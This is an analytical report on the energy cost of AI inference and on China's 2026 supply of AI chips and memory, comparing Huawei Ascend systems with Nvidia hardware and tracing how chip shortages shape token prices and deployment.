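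The energy used to move data falls more slowly than the energy used for computation, because the wires that cross a large processor stay almost as long when the transistors shrink. According to Cadence, which makes chip-design software, Google's engineers found that the energy per operation fell 2.6-fold on average between the 45- and 7-nanometre processes, but the energy for reading on-chip SRAM fell only 1.3- to 2.4-fold. The energy for external memory fell 6.3-fold, though only because the memory was packaged close to the processor, which is also possible for chips made with older processes. The energy for reading SRAM has also fallen little in newer processes. *LLMET* (2026), a modelling study, estimates that reading a 1 GB block takes 2.78 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit at 7 nanometres and 2.42 at 3 nanometres, a saving of 13 per cent.

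Decode is the stage of inference most affected by the energy needed to move data. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) lists 1.31 picojoules for a 32-bit operation at 7 nanometres and 250 to 450 picojoules for an access to high-bandwidth memory. If each access fetches 64 bits, fetching one 32-bit number takes roughly 100 to 170 times as much energy as calculating with it.

Google's TPUs show both effects. The estimates below come from *Auto-Scaling Heterogeneous Neural Processing Units for Energy and Cost-Efficient LLM Serving* (Xue, Chang and Huang, 2026).

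| Chip | Process | Trillion 16-bit operations per joule | GB read from HBM per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 (2021) | 7 nm | 1.07 | 11.1 |
| TPU v5e (2023) | 7 nm | 0.72 | 6.9 |
| TPU v5p (2023) | 7 nm | 1.16 | 18.5 |
| TPU v6e (2024) | 4 nm | 3.50 | 13.5 |

Xue and colleagues inferred all the efficiency figures from public data and their own experiments. They also inferred which process was used for every chip except the v4. By these estimates, the v6e does three times as much arithmetic per joule as the v5p. By TSMC's figures, moving from 7 nanometres to the 5-nanometre family, which includes its 4-nanometre process, would account for a factor of only about 1.4. Much of the rest probably came from design, since Google also doubled the width of the grids in which the chip multiplies matrices. The v5e and v5p differ 1.6-fold in efficiency even though they use the same process.

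The v5p, made with the older process, uses less energy than the v6e to read memory but more to compute. If a model uses 5 billion 16-bit weights (10 GB) for each token, a 5,000-token prompt needs 50 trillion operations, which take 43 joules on the v5p and 14 on the v6e. Writing a 500-token answer for one user requires reading the weights 500 times, which takes 270 joules on the v5p and 370 on the v6e. In simulations by Xue and colleagues, the v6e used the least energy for prefill (processing the prompt) and the v5p used the least for decode (writing the answer).

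### The power of whole systems

Accelerators also need host processors and network equipment, so a whole system's power draw is a better guide to energy use than a chip's rating. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 draws 559 kW and Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack draws 145 kW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications* lists about 100 kW for a compute cabinet of 64 newer Ascend 950DT chips. None of these figures was measured in a running service.

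| | CloudMatrix 384 | Atlas 950 cabinet | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 64 | 72 |
| Power, kW | 559 | about 100 | 145 |
| Power per chip, kW | 1.46 | 1.56 | 2.01 |
| Watts per trillion 16-bit operations a second | 1.87 | 3.2 | 0.81 |
| Watts per TB/s of memory bandwidth | 455 | 391 | 252 |

CloudMatrix therefore needs 2.3 times as much power as Nvidia's rack for the same arithmetic, but only 1.8 times as much for the same memory bandwidth. Patel and colleagues give slightly higher ratios, 2.5 and 1.9, and put CloudMatrix's total power at 4.1 times that of Nvidia's rack. Their ratios would fit an estimate of about 136 kW for Nvidia's rack.

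The Ascend 950 appears less energy-efficient than its predecessor in 16-bit arithmetic. At 4 bits, however, its cabinet needs 0.88 watts per trillion operations a second, slightly less than the 0.97 watts CloudMatrix needs at 8 bits, the lowest precision used in the CloudMatrix tests. The Ascend 950 specification describes a version of the chip with 96 GB of memory and lists arithmetic speeds about a tenth below those Huawei announced in 2025.

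Much of a system's power goes to parts other than the accelerator. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei rates the Atlas 350, a card that uses the 950PR, at 600 watts, 200 watts more than Nvidia's H20. If the 950DT draws a similar amount, more than half of the cabinet's rating covers other equipment and spare capacity.

Reading memory also takes a smaller share of power than the energy per operation suggests. At 250 to 450 picojoules per 64 bits, an Ascend 910C that reads 3.2 TB per second uses 100 to 180 watts to do so, about a tenth of its 1.46 kW share of CloudMatrix's power. *Upright DRAM on Logic* (2026), which models a single accelerator package without the system around it, puts memory at no more than 33 per cent of the power in decode and 6 per cent in prefill. It assumes that the logic always draws its maximum power, so memory's true share in decode could be higher. In that model, a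 faster memory design cuts the energy per token by 13 per cent, mostly because the logic runs for less time. A slow chip similarly wastes energy because everything around it stays on for longer.

### What a million tokens cost in electricity

The energy for each token is the power of the system divided by the number of tokens it produces per second:

energy per token = power ÷ throughput

Each 910C in CloudMatrix accounts for 1,456 watts and decoded 1,943 tokens a second in the 2025 tests. That is 0.75 joules per token, or 0.21 kWh per million tokens. Tom's Hardware reported that the average price of electricity in mainland China fell from $90.70 per MWh in 2022 to $56 "in some regions" in 2025. This exaggerates the fall because it compares a national average with prices in the cheapest regions. At those two prices, the electricity for a million decoded tokens costs 1.2 to 1.9 US cents.

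Prefill takes about a third as much energy per token as generating the answer, because the chip processed 5,655 prompt tokens a second. It can still account for most of a request's energy when the prompt is long. A 4,096-token prompt takes about 1,050 joules, while a 256-token answer takes about 190.

The next table applies the formula to decoding on both companies' chips, with electricity at $56 per MWh. The R1 figures use prompts of about 2,000 tokens, and the 910C is somewhat faster at that length than in the calculation above. The last row assumes that the unnamed competitor in DeepSeek's live comparison was a GB200. Neither calculation includes cooling for the building.

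| Chip | Model | Tokens/s per chip | kWh per million tokens | US cents per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | DeepSeek-R1 | 2,360 | 0.17 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia GB200 | DeepSeek-R1 | 9,087 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| Ascend 950DT | V4.1 Flash | 7,409 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| Nvidia GB200 (assumed) | V4.1 Flash | 17,840 | 0.03 | 0.2 |

The 910C uses 2.8 times as much energy per token as the GB200, and the 950DT uses 1.9 times as much. The 950DT's figure would be higher if it and the GB200 gave each user the same speed. But even the 910C's extra electricity costs less than a cent per million tokens.

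DeepSeek's off-peak price for a million new input tokens is 1 yuan, or about 14 US cents, while the electricity to process them on a 950DT costs about a tenth of a cent. A card that earns DeepSeek 118 yuan an hour, roughly $17, uses 9 to 14 cents' worth of electricity in that time even if it draws its full share of the cabinet's rated power, which is less than 1 per cent of revenue. Even if cooling increased electricity use by half, the share would be little more than 1 per cent.

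A 950DT costs more than the electricity it uses. Running one at full rating for four years takes about 55,000 kWh, or $3,100 at $56 per MWh, compared with an assumed purchase price of $20,000. Electricity is also a small share of the cost of using Nvidia's chips. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, estimate that owning and running a GB200 costs $1.84 per hour. At Chinese prices, electricity would account for 11 to 18 cents of that.

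### Rubin and the cost of speed

Nvidia's Rubin generation widens the efficiency gap, but the size of the increase depends on the comparison. In *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300 on software agents' coding tasks. Nvidia made the measurements itself, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed them when Nvidia published the claim.

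Ibarra and colleagues found that an earlier claim of a tenfold gain, based on tests by the cloud company CoreWeave, came from comparing Rubin with a GB200 running 2025 software. Against a GB300 with software from July 2026, Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt at up to 100 tokens a second per user, about four times as many at 200, and 5.4 times as many at 300, a speed the GB300 could barely deliver. CoreWeave used an engineering sample and an old model, DeepSeek-R1, so Rubin's results will probably improve.

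If a 950DT needs nearly twice the energy of a GB200 for each token, it probably needs about four times the energy of a Rubin chip at moderate speeds, and more at high speeds. Fast answers use a lot of energy on any of these chips. At 300 tokens a second per user, Rubin produced 96,446 tokens a second per megawatt, or about 10 joules per output token, including prefill. On CloudMatrix, tightening the limit from 50 to 15 milliseconds per token cut output to 538 tokens a second per chip. If the power stayed the same, each token took 2.7 joules instead of 0.75.

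### When a site runs short of power

Once a data centre has used up its grid connection, inefficient chips limit its output as well as adding to its electricity bill. A site with 100 MW for its computing equipment can run 64,000 Ascend 950DTs, which decode about 470 million tokens a second at DeepSeek's live rate, or about 50,000 GB200s, which decode nearly 890 million. An owner who has to use Ascends therefore loses almost half the site's potential output, however cheap the electricity is.

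American data-centre operators are often short of power. Nvidia argues in its marketing that throughput per megawatt determines such a data centre's revenue, and it offers software that fits up to 40 per cent more GPUs into the same power budget. Patel and colleagues argue that China faces the opposite problem, with "No Power Constraints, just Silicon Constraints". They point out that since 2011 China has added generating capacity equal to that of the entire US grid. At 1.5 kW each, the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would draw about 2.3 GW, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors.

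A data centre may not get a connection in a city that is short of substations or transmission lines, even if power stations elsewhere in the country have capacity to spare. But inference can move to where there is spare power more easily than most industries, because distance adds little to the delay. A signal takes about 20 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back, and DeepSeek's users already wait a median of 277 milliseconds for the first token.

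The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. Halving the price of electricity offsets the added electricity cost of a chip that uses twice as much energy per token, which is about the gap between the 950DT and the GB200. The discount saves a service like DeepSeek's less than half of 1 per cent of revenue. It matters more to an operator that has older chips or sells tokens much more cheaply. It does not help a site get more power if its grid connection is already at capacity.

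### DeepSeek's gigawatt plan

DeepSeek is building a data centre in Inner Mongolia that may eventually draw power on a gigawatt scale. The company plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips there, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. DeepSeek intends to use the chips for inference and has no current plans to train models on them.

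At 1.56 kW each, 160,000 chips would draw 250 MW, not counting cooling. A year's electricity at $56 per MWh would cost about $120 million, while the chips would cost $3.2 billion at the assumed price. Using the whole gigawatt would take up to 640,000 of Huawei's 950DTs, about twice as many as Epoch AI expects the company to make in 2026.

Huawei's chip output, rather than the electricity supply, determines how soon DeepSeek can expand its computing capacity. Сизов (2026), in *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei*, reports that a shortage of parts such as advanced memory will limit production of Huawei's Ascend 950DT to hundreds of thousands of chips this year, and that DeepSeek's order could take more than a year to fill. According to CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026), DeepSeek's V4 Pro service already has limited throughput, which the company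 blames on scarce high-end computing power, and DeepSeek expects to cut the service's price sharply once Ascend 950 systems arrive in large numbers.

Plentiful power still gives Chinese operators more freedom in how they use the chips they have. Patel and colleagues argue that it makes sense for Huawei to connect more chips using thousands of optical links, even though the resulting systems are less efficient. Running each chip faster helps less, because decode hardly speeds up unless the memory gets faster too. If the voltage has to rise in proportion to the clock speed, a 10 per cent faster chip also draws about 33 per cent more power (1.1³ ≈ 1.33).

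The larger benefit is that old chips can stay in service. At $56 per MWh, a 910C uses about 8 cents' worth of electricity an hour and can decode 7 million tokens in that time, so the revenue exceeds the electricity cost even at very low token prices. An operator with spare power can keep running it alongside a better chip, while one with limited power would have to switch it off to free up power for the better chip.

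## How many chips China can make

China can power far more accelerators than it can get, so the number of chips largely determines how much inference its companies can offer. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Only 320,000 of them will be 950DTs, the version best suited to decode. Those chips need high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese factories have barely begun to produce.

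### From wafer to finished chip

An Ascend needs working processor dies, working memory and a package that joins them, and whichever runs out first limits production:

finished chips = packaging yield × the lesser of (good dies ÷ dies per chip) and (good memory ÷ memory per chip)

At the defect rate in Epoch AI's yield example, one SMIC wafer provides enough good dies for about 25 Ascend 950s or seven 910Cs. If one package in five fails, Huawei's 1.07 million 950s, counting both versions, take about 54,000 wafers a year, and 430,000 910Cs take about 77,000. Together they need about 11,000 wafers a month. Huawei's phone chips come from the same factories, and making 30 million of them a year at the example's 70 per cent yield would take another 7,800 wafers a month.

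Huawei may need fewer new wafers than this because it probably has dies left over. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, more than Huawei had memory for.

Packaging failures waste memory as well as dies. To finish 1.5 million chips at an 80 per cent yield, Huawei's suppliers must assemble almost 1.9 million. A 90 per cent yield would give an eighth more chips from the same parts. Chinese companies such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged chips for decades, and Epoch AI considers this a national strength. But it gives no figure for their capacity and warns that its estimates for domestic memory become upper limits if packaging or dies run short first.

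### Epoch AI's count for 2026

Epoch AI works out how many chips each source of memory can support, adds them up, and converts the total into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the rated arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100. The table's last two columns apply the chips' published speeds to Epoch AI's counts. The second-to-last column compares arithmetic speed, and the last compares memory bandwidth.

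| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents, arithmetic | H100-equivalents, bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 | 360,000 |
| 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 350,000 | 410,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 | 290,000 |
| 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | about 890,000 | about 1,150,000 |

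Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output at 880,000 H100-equivalents, measured by arithmetic performance. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, worth 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's output would be just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Using the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals that most favour Huawei, the figure would still be only 6 per cent.

Half of the chip count comes from a press report that Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of its 950PR chips. The total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips. Both reports describe Huawei's shipping plans, so their agreement is weak evidence of how many chips it made.

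The number of 950DTs with Chinese memory is especially doubtful. Downing reported that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of late November. If Huawei made none of those 240,000 chips this year, its total computing power would be 14 per cent lower, but its total memory bandwidth would be a quarter lower and its number of 950DTs three-quarters lower. DeepSeek's live service is evidence that 950DTs exist, but not of how many there are.

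### Earlier estimates

Estimates of China's AI chip output have varied widely. According to McGuire, the US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei alone would ship 805,000, which is close to Epoch AI's later figure. Part of the gap could come from differences in what was counted, since many of Huawei's chips contained Taiwanese dies and Korean memory.

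McGuire's main scenario for 2026 was a million Huawei chips, equal to less than 3 per cent of Nvidia's computing power. His aggressive scenario was two million chips, equal to about 4 per cent. Epoch AI's estimate falls between the two.

Patel and colleagues were more pessimistic about 2026. They expected Huawei to make fewer Ascends than in 2025 unless it smuggled memory, because Chinese HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000. They thought Huawei could have made more than 5 million if HBM were unlimited. Their estimate of how many chips Chinese HBM could supply is close to Epoch AI's 240,000. The two totals differ mainly because Epoch AI includes the 950PR, which needs no HBM, and assumes that the foreign stockpile lasted longer.

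Growth in the number of chips Huawei makes overstates growth in its decode capacity, because the 950PR has less memory bandwidth than the 910C. If every Ascend made in 2025 had a 910C's bandwidth, the number of chips made would rise by almost 90 per cent in 2026, but their combined bandwidth would rise by only about 50 per cent.

### The foreign stockpile

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before US memory controls took effect. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance deadline at the end of December 2024.

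Epoch AI estimates what was left at the start of 2026 by subtraction. It assumes that each stack holds 16 GB, that Huawei received 80 per cent of them, and that a fifth of packages failed:

- Huawei's share: 13 million × 0.8 × 16 GB = 166 million GB
- Used in late 2024 and 2025: (300,000 910Bs × 64 GB + 610,000 910Cs × 128 GB) ÷ 0.8 = 122 million GB
- Left over: about 45 million GB, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs

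Epoch AI raises this to 430,000 because it thinks smuggled memory replaced some of the stockpile in 2025. If Huawei received 70 per cent of the stacks instead of the assumed 80, the leftover memory would be enough for only 150,000 chips.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026. The 910Cs supply more than a third of the bandwidth in Epoch's estimate for that year. To replace them in 2027, Huawei would need about 340,000 extra 950DTs, which is more than it is expected to make in all of 2026.

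### Smuggled memory

Epoch AI estimates smuggling from the published revenues of CoAsia and Faraday, two Samsung distributors that allegedly helped HBM reach China. Epoch AI assumes that their unusually high revenue came from selling smuggled memory at $15 per GB, and assigns 80 per cent of that memory to Huawei. It calls the result highly speculative. At $15 per GB, the 80,000 950DTs in its count contain about $115 million of memory. If smugglers charged $30 per GB, the same revenue would account for half as many chips.

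Patel and colleagues believed in 2025 that this route had closed, because the distributors' revenues had returned to normal. But Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, say some Chinese companies still obtain HBM3. Their industry contacts say some of it passes through foreign offices or partner companies in third countries. Some arrives in partly assembled modules that exporters can still ship legally, and Chinese companies then remove the memory and attach it to their own chips.

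Smuggling could help Huawei a great deal and still leave it far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI considers an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supply to it. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Huawei's output would still be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

### Why CXMT makes so little HBM

China's main hope for replacing foreign HBM is CXMT, the country's largest maker of DRAM, the type of memory chip used to make HBM. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have capacity for about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, not far below that of the US company Micron. But they expect only 30,000 of those to go to HBM, up from 5,000 a year earlier. They expect that number to rise to 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028.

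Profit is one reason for CXMT to favour ordinary DRAM over HBM. A worldwide shortage has pushed up the price of ordinary DRAM, and CXMT's operating margin reached about 70 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. A wafer of ordinary DRAM also holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. CXMT's share prospectus doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues assume that government pressure will make CXMT move more wafers to HBM anyway. If Beijing pushed harder, CXMT could ease China's HBM shortage faster than they forecast, but its profits would fall.

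Yield is the other reason. A crack, a warped die or a bad connection can ruin a whole stack of HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate that for eight-layer HBM3, 35 per cent of CXMT's dies work and 70 per cent of its stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25 per cent. If each layer adds the same risk, 59 per cent of twelve-layer stacks would survive, and the overall yield would fall to about 20 per cent.

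This affects which version of the 950DT Huawei can make. Epoch AI assumes that the 2026 chips have four eight-layer stacks, or 96 GB, instead of the 144 GB that four twelve-layer stacks would provide. Both versions read memory at 4 TB per second, but the 96 GB version can hold caches for fewer users.

Reports from the second half of 2026 are consistent with a slow start. CXMT had begun to make small quantities of HBM3E, a faster type, by August, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. At the end of October, Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, cited a Reuters report that CXMT would start production within two months, with only 20 to 30 per cent of its chips working. The South Korean company SK Hynix achieves around 70 per cent, a yield that would give CXMT nearly three times as much memory from the same wafers.

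New capacity also takes time to produce finished chips. Epoch AI allows five months from the start of a memory wafer to a complete Ascend, so wafers that CXMT starts after July 2026 count towards 2027. Epoch AI also assumes that CXMT reaches each year's forecast wafer rate only at the end of that year. Together, these assumptions cut the 2026 estimate for domestic memory by three quarters.

### Whether SMIC's wafers are scarce again

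Patel and colleagues forecast in September 2025 that SMIC's capacity would no longer limit Ascend production by the end of that year. They expected its capacity for 7-nanometre-class and denser chips to reach 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They also noted that in trade talks Beijing had asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines.

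Later reports describe a tighter supply of wafers. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites sources who told *Nikkei* in February that all of China produced fewer than 20,000 such wafers, presumably per month. That is less than half the number Patel and colleagues attributed to SMIC alone, and the Ascends and phone chips in the calculation above would use almost all of it. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (July 2026), Liang and Li called this capacity a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than the ability to design chips.

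SMIC's own results are less informative because they cover all of its processes, most of them much older than 7 nanometres. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that the company ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity in the second quarter and told customers to expect higher prices. It also added capacity for 8,000 large wafers a month, according to Channel Insider. Its record third quarter owed much to power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026).

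The forecast and the later reports can both be partly right, because different shortages limit different chips. Without more HBM, extra wafers don't produce more 950DTs. But the 950PR needs no HBM, and each wafer yields about 20 finished chips after packaging losses. Another 5,000 wafers a month would be enough for 1.2 million more 950PRs a year. HBM therefore limits how much decode capacity Huawei can add, while wafers may limit prefill capacity and the output of smaller chip designers.

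Several other factories could add wafers. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, can reportedly make 7-nanometre-class chips and aims for several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. At the yields assumed here, 3,000 wafers a month could supply dies for about 700,000 Ascend 950s a year, though a new production line would probably have lower yields. Patel and colleagues cited reports that factories linked to Huawei could together outproduce SMIC in 2026. But in February, TrendForce described one of them as a base for research and pilot production and said another was still aiming to make chips below 10 nanometres.

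*Nikkei*'s sources said China wanted to reach 100,000 advanced wafers within one or two years. US controls on chipmaking machines make that uncertain. If China succeeds, HBM and packaging will matter even more.

### Arithmetic and bandwidth in 2028

Epoch AI also estimates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, without the stockpile, smuggling or the 950PR. The table shows how many times larger Nvidia's output is. Each year's total is Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM multiplied by its advantage per GB.

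| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Arithmetic per GB of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total arithmetic | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |
| Bandwidth per GB of memory | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| Total bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

Epoch AI's shares of about 1 per cent for arithmetic and 3.2 per cent for bandwidth come from the 2028 totals. Huawei catches up in memory supply, but each chip falls further behind in the arithmetic and bandwidth it delivers with that memory.

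With memory from every source included, China's 1.5 million chips in 2026 have between 5 and 6 per cent of the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's output that year, but less than 4 per cent of its arithmetic capacity.

The 2028 figures depend on Nvidia's plans as well as Huawei's. Epoch AI assumes Nvidia's main chip that year will have 256 GB of memory, but reported figures range from 192 GB to 1 TB. Huawei has also moved the launch of its Ascend 960DT to the first quarter of 2027, about three quarters earlier than in the plan Epoch AI used (Reuters, *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips*, 2026). The earlier launch does not give Huawei more HBM, so it may affect the mix of chips the company makes more than the total number.

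Epoch AI roughly calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year in 2030 if Chinese factories processed 2 million DRAM wafers a month and used 30 per cent of them for HBM. That is up to twenty times Huawei's 2026 output, but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

### Compared with what China would buy

Nvidia sells to the whole world, so a better comparison is with what Chinese customers might have bought without export controls. Before the controls, China provided 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, according to McGuire. The same share of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 4.6 to 5.8 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's 880,000 equal 15 to 19 per cent of that.

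Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and Biren also make their own AI chips and are all increasing production. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of domestic AI computing power at about 80 per cent, which would bring the national total to 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a fifth of what China might have bought from Nvidia. This is a loose estimate, because if Huawei's share were 70 per cent, the other companies would make about 380,000 H100-equivalents instead of 220,000.

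These companies also compete with Huawei for wafers and memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75 per cent of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65 per cent in 2028. Lower output at Huawei may therefore offset part of any growth at Cambricon or Alibaba.

Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun (Eric Xu), says that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Outselling Nvidia there is not hard while the US and Chinese governments both restrict its sales. Xu also admitted in September that capacity was tight and that Huawei could hardly meet demand even in China, according to 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026). This admission is more credible than most company statements because Huawei has good reason to reassure customers about supply.

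The same article reports that experts saw another sign of shortage in Huawei's decision to announce an Ascend 960 system of 4,096 chips instead of 15,488. This is weaker evidence, because Huawei can put the same total number of chips into a larger number of small systems.

Huawei's output can fall short of Nvidia's and still support a lot of ordinary use. At DeepSeek's live rate of 7,409 tokens a second per card, 320,000 950DTs running V4.1 Flash at full load around the clock could generate about 200 trillion tokens a day. This assumes that other chips do the prefill. A larger model would produce far fewer tokens. If Huawei made only the 80,000 950DTs that Epoch AI attributes to smuggled memory, the figure would be about 50 trillion.

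## What has happened to AI deployment in China

Chinese AI companies have too few chips for everything they want to do, so they must divide them between serving users and training new models. In 2026 they processed far more tokens than in 2025, usually at higher prices, and several postponed new models.

### Two uses for the same chips

Training now includes a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates trial answers and developers reward the best ones. Generating those answers takes much of the running time. Suppose a laboratory has 100 Nvidia cards and spends 60 per cent of their time generating answers. If a domestic card does 0.37 times as much inference as an Nvidia card, the ratio in DeepSeek's revenue comparison, about 160 domestic cards could take over that work and free 60 Nvidia cards to update the model's weights. But those 160 cards could not serve customers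 at the same time.

Agents increase demand for inference. An industry executive quoted by 郭 (2026) in *词元涨价之后 谁在为AI付费？* says a simple question and answer may use about a hundred tokens, while an agent that writes code or analyses data uses 10 to 100 times as many. If one request in twenty comes from an agent that uses 50 times as many tokens as a chat, agents account for 72 per cent of all tokens. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) reports that Tencent said its Hunyuan 3 model drew 68 times as many token calls in its first week as its predecessor had.

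A company can get more from a mixed fleet by giving each kind of chip the work it does best. Suppose a company has 100 Nvidia cards and 100 domestic ones. A domestic card does 37% as much inference as an Nvidia card, or 15% as much training. The training figure is an assumption, close to the ratio of the Ascend 950's 4-bit arithmetic speed to the B300's.

| How the company uses its cards | Inference, units | Training, units |
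|---|---|---|
| Half of each kind on each job | 68.5 | 57.5 |
| All domestic cards and 31.5 Nvidia cards on inference | 68.5 | 68.5 |
| Second row, minus 30 Nvidia cards taken from training | 68.5 | 38.5 |
| Second row, minus 30 Nvidia cards taken from inference | 38.5 | 68.5 |

With an even split, 50 Nvidia cards and 50 domestic ones do 50 + 18.5 = 68.5 units of inference, and the other 50 of each do 50 + 7.5 = 57.5 units of training. If all the domestic cards move to inference, they supply 37 units, so inference needs only 31.5 Nvidia cards and the other 68.5 can be used for training. The company gets 19 per cent more training while serving as many users as before.

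If the company then loses 30 Nvidia cards to a new rule, it has to cut one activity by 44 per cent or spread the loss over both. Firms therefore partly choose which activity the controls slow. They had already made part of that choice before the US tightened its rules in November, because they rented Nvidia chips abroad largely for training. A rule against such rentals affects training first, and it affects users only if the companies replace the lost cards with cards that now serve users.

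### Users and tokens

More than 700 million people in China, just over half the population, had used generative AI by the middle of 2026, according to IT之家's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量* (2026). Token use has grown much faster than the number of users. Official figures in 人民网's *日均词元调用量增长超千倍 我国智能经济增长态势强劲* (2026) show it rising from about 100 billion tokens a day at the start of 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026.

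Two official figures for June 2026 differ almost threefold. CCID, a research institute of the industry ministry, put China's total at more than 175 trillion tokens a day. CAICT, another ministry institute, put it at about 500 trillion, nearly four times the December 2025 level, according to 澎湃新闻's *信通院报告：大模型价格回升明显，词元价格翻倍* (2026).

The two institutes probably count different things, and the most likely difference is in how they treat cached input. By October, a single DeepSeek cluster was handling 155 trillion tokens a day, most of them presumably cached. That is nearly CCID's total for the whole country in June. DeepSeek's traffic may have grown after June, and some of its customers are abroad, but CCID is very unlikely to have counted all cached tokens.

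CGTN's *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026, says report* (2026) reports a full-year forecast that averages 274 trillion tokens a day. If CAICT's count is right, Chinese services had used about half of that annual total by the end of June, and daily use would have to fall by almost half to match the forecast. If CCID's count is right, use would have to average about 400 trillion tokens a day in the second half of the year. The forecast fits neither series well, and growth rates that mix the two series are unreliable.

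Divided among 700 million users, 175 trillion tokens a day is 250,000 per user, and 500 trillion is more than 700,000. People read only a small part of either total, so most of the volume must come from agents, business software and repeated input. A chip shortage could therefore hold back automated work substantially before ordinary chatbot users noticed.

CCID also reports that inference used more data than training for the first time, and takes this as a sign that China has moved from developing models to using them. But data volume is a poor guide to how companies divide their chips, since a cached token takes almost no computation to process. Adoption figures are a poor guide too. More than 30 per cent of China's larger manufacturers use AI, according to Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026), but a factory that runs one small inspection model counts as much as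 one that runs thousands of agents.

Computing capacity has grown quickly too. Xinhua puts the national total for AI at 2,185 exaflops (billion billion operations a second) at the end of June, 2.8 times as much as a year earlier. 每经网's *全国日均词元调用量实现千倍级增长* (2026) gives 2,450 a month later. Token use grew faster, almost fourfold in six months by CAICT's count, and more efficient models made up some of the difference. The internet data industry's electricity use rose only a little over 40 per cent in a year, which also suggests greater efficiency, though that industry includes a lot of ordinary computing.

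### Prices and rationing

Prices suggest that the controls have affected deployment more than rising use alone would indicate. CAICT tracked the prices of the leading services from January to August 2026 and converted them to a common standard.

| | China, 2025 | China, 2026 | Foreign models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised price, yuan | 6.8 (second half) | 13.46 | 117.8 |
| Output speed, tokens/s | 38 | 78 (August) | 113 (August) |
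| Wait for first token, seconds | 0.78 | 1.26 (August) | 2.08 (August) |

Chinese customers paid twice as much as in late 2025 and waited longer for an answer to begin, but then received it twice as fast. CAICT attributes the longer wait to larger models, longer inputs and more requests, and it found the same trend abroad. The doubled price is an average over a changing set of models. 郭 notes that flagship models account for most of the increase, while prices for small and basic open models rose much less. Moonshot charges 100 yuan per million output tokens for Kimi K3, more than three times the price of its predecessor, and Zhipu (also called Z.AI) has raised prices three times this year. Zhipu's chief executive described its increases as a return to normal commercial value after a long price war.

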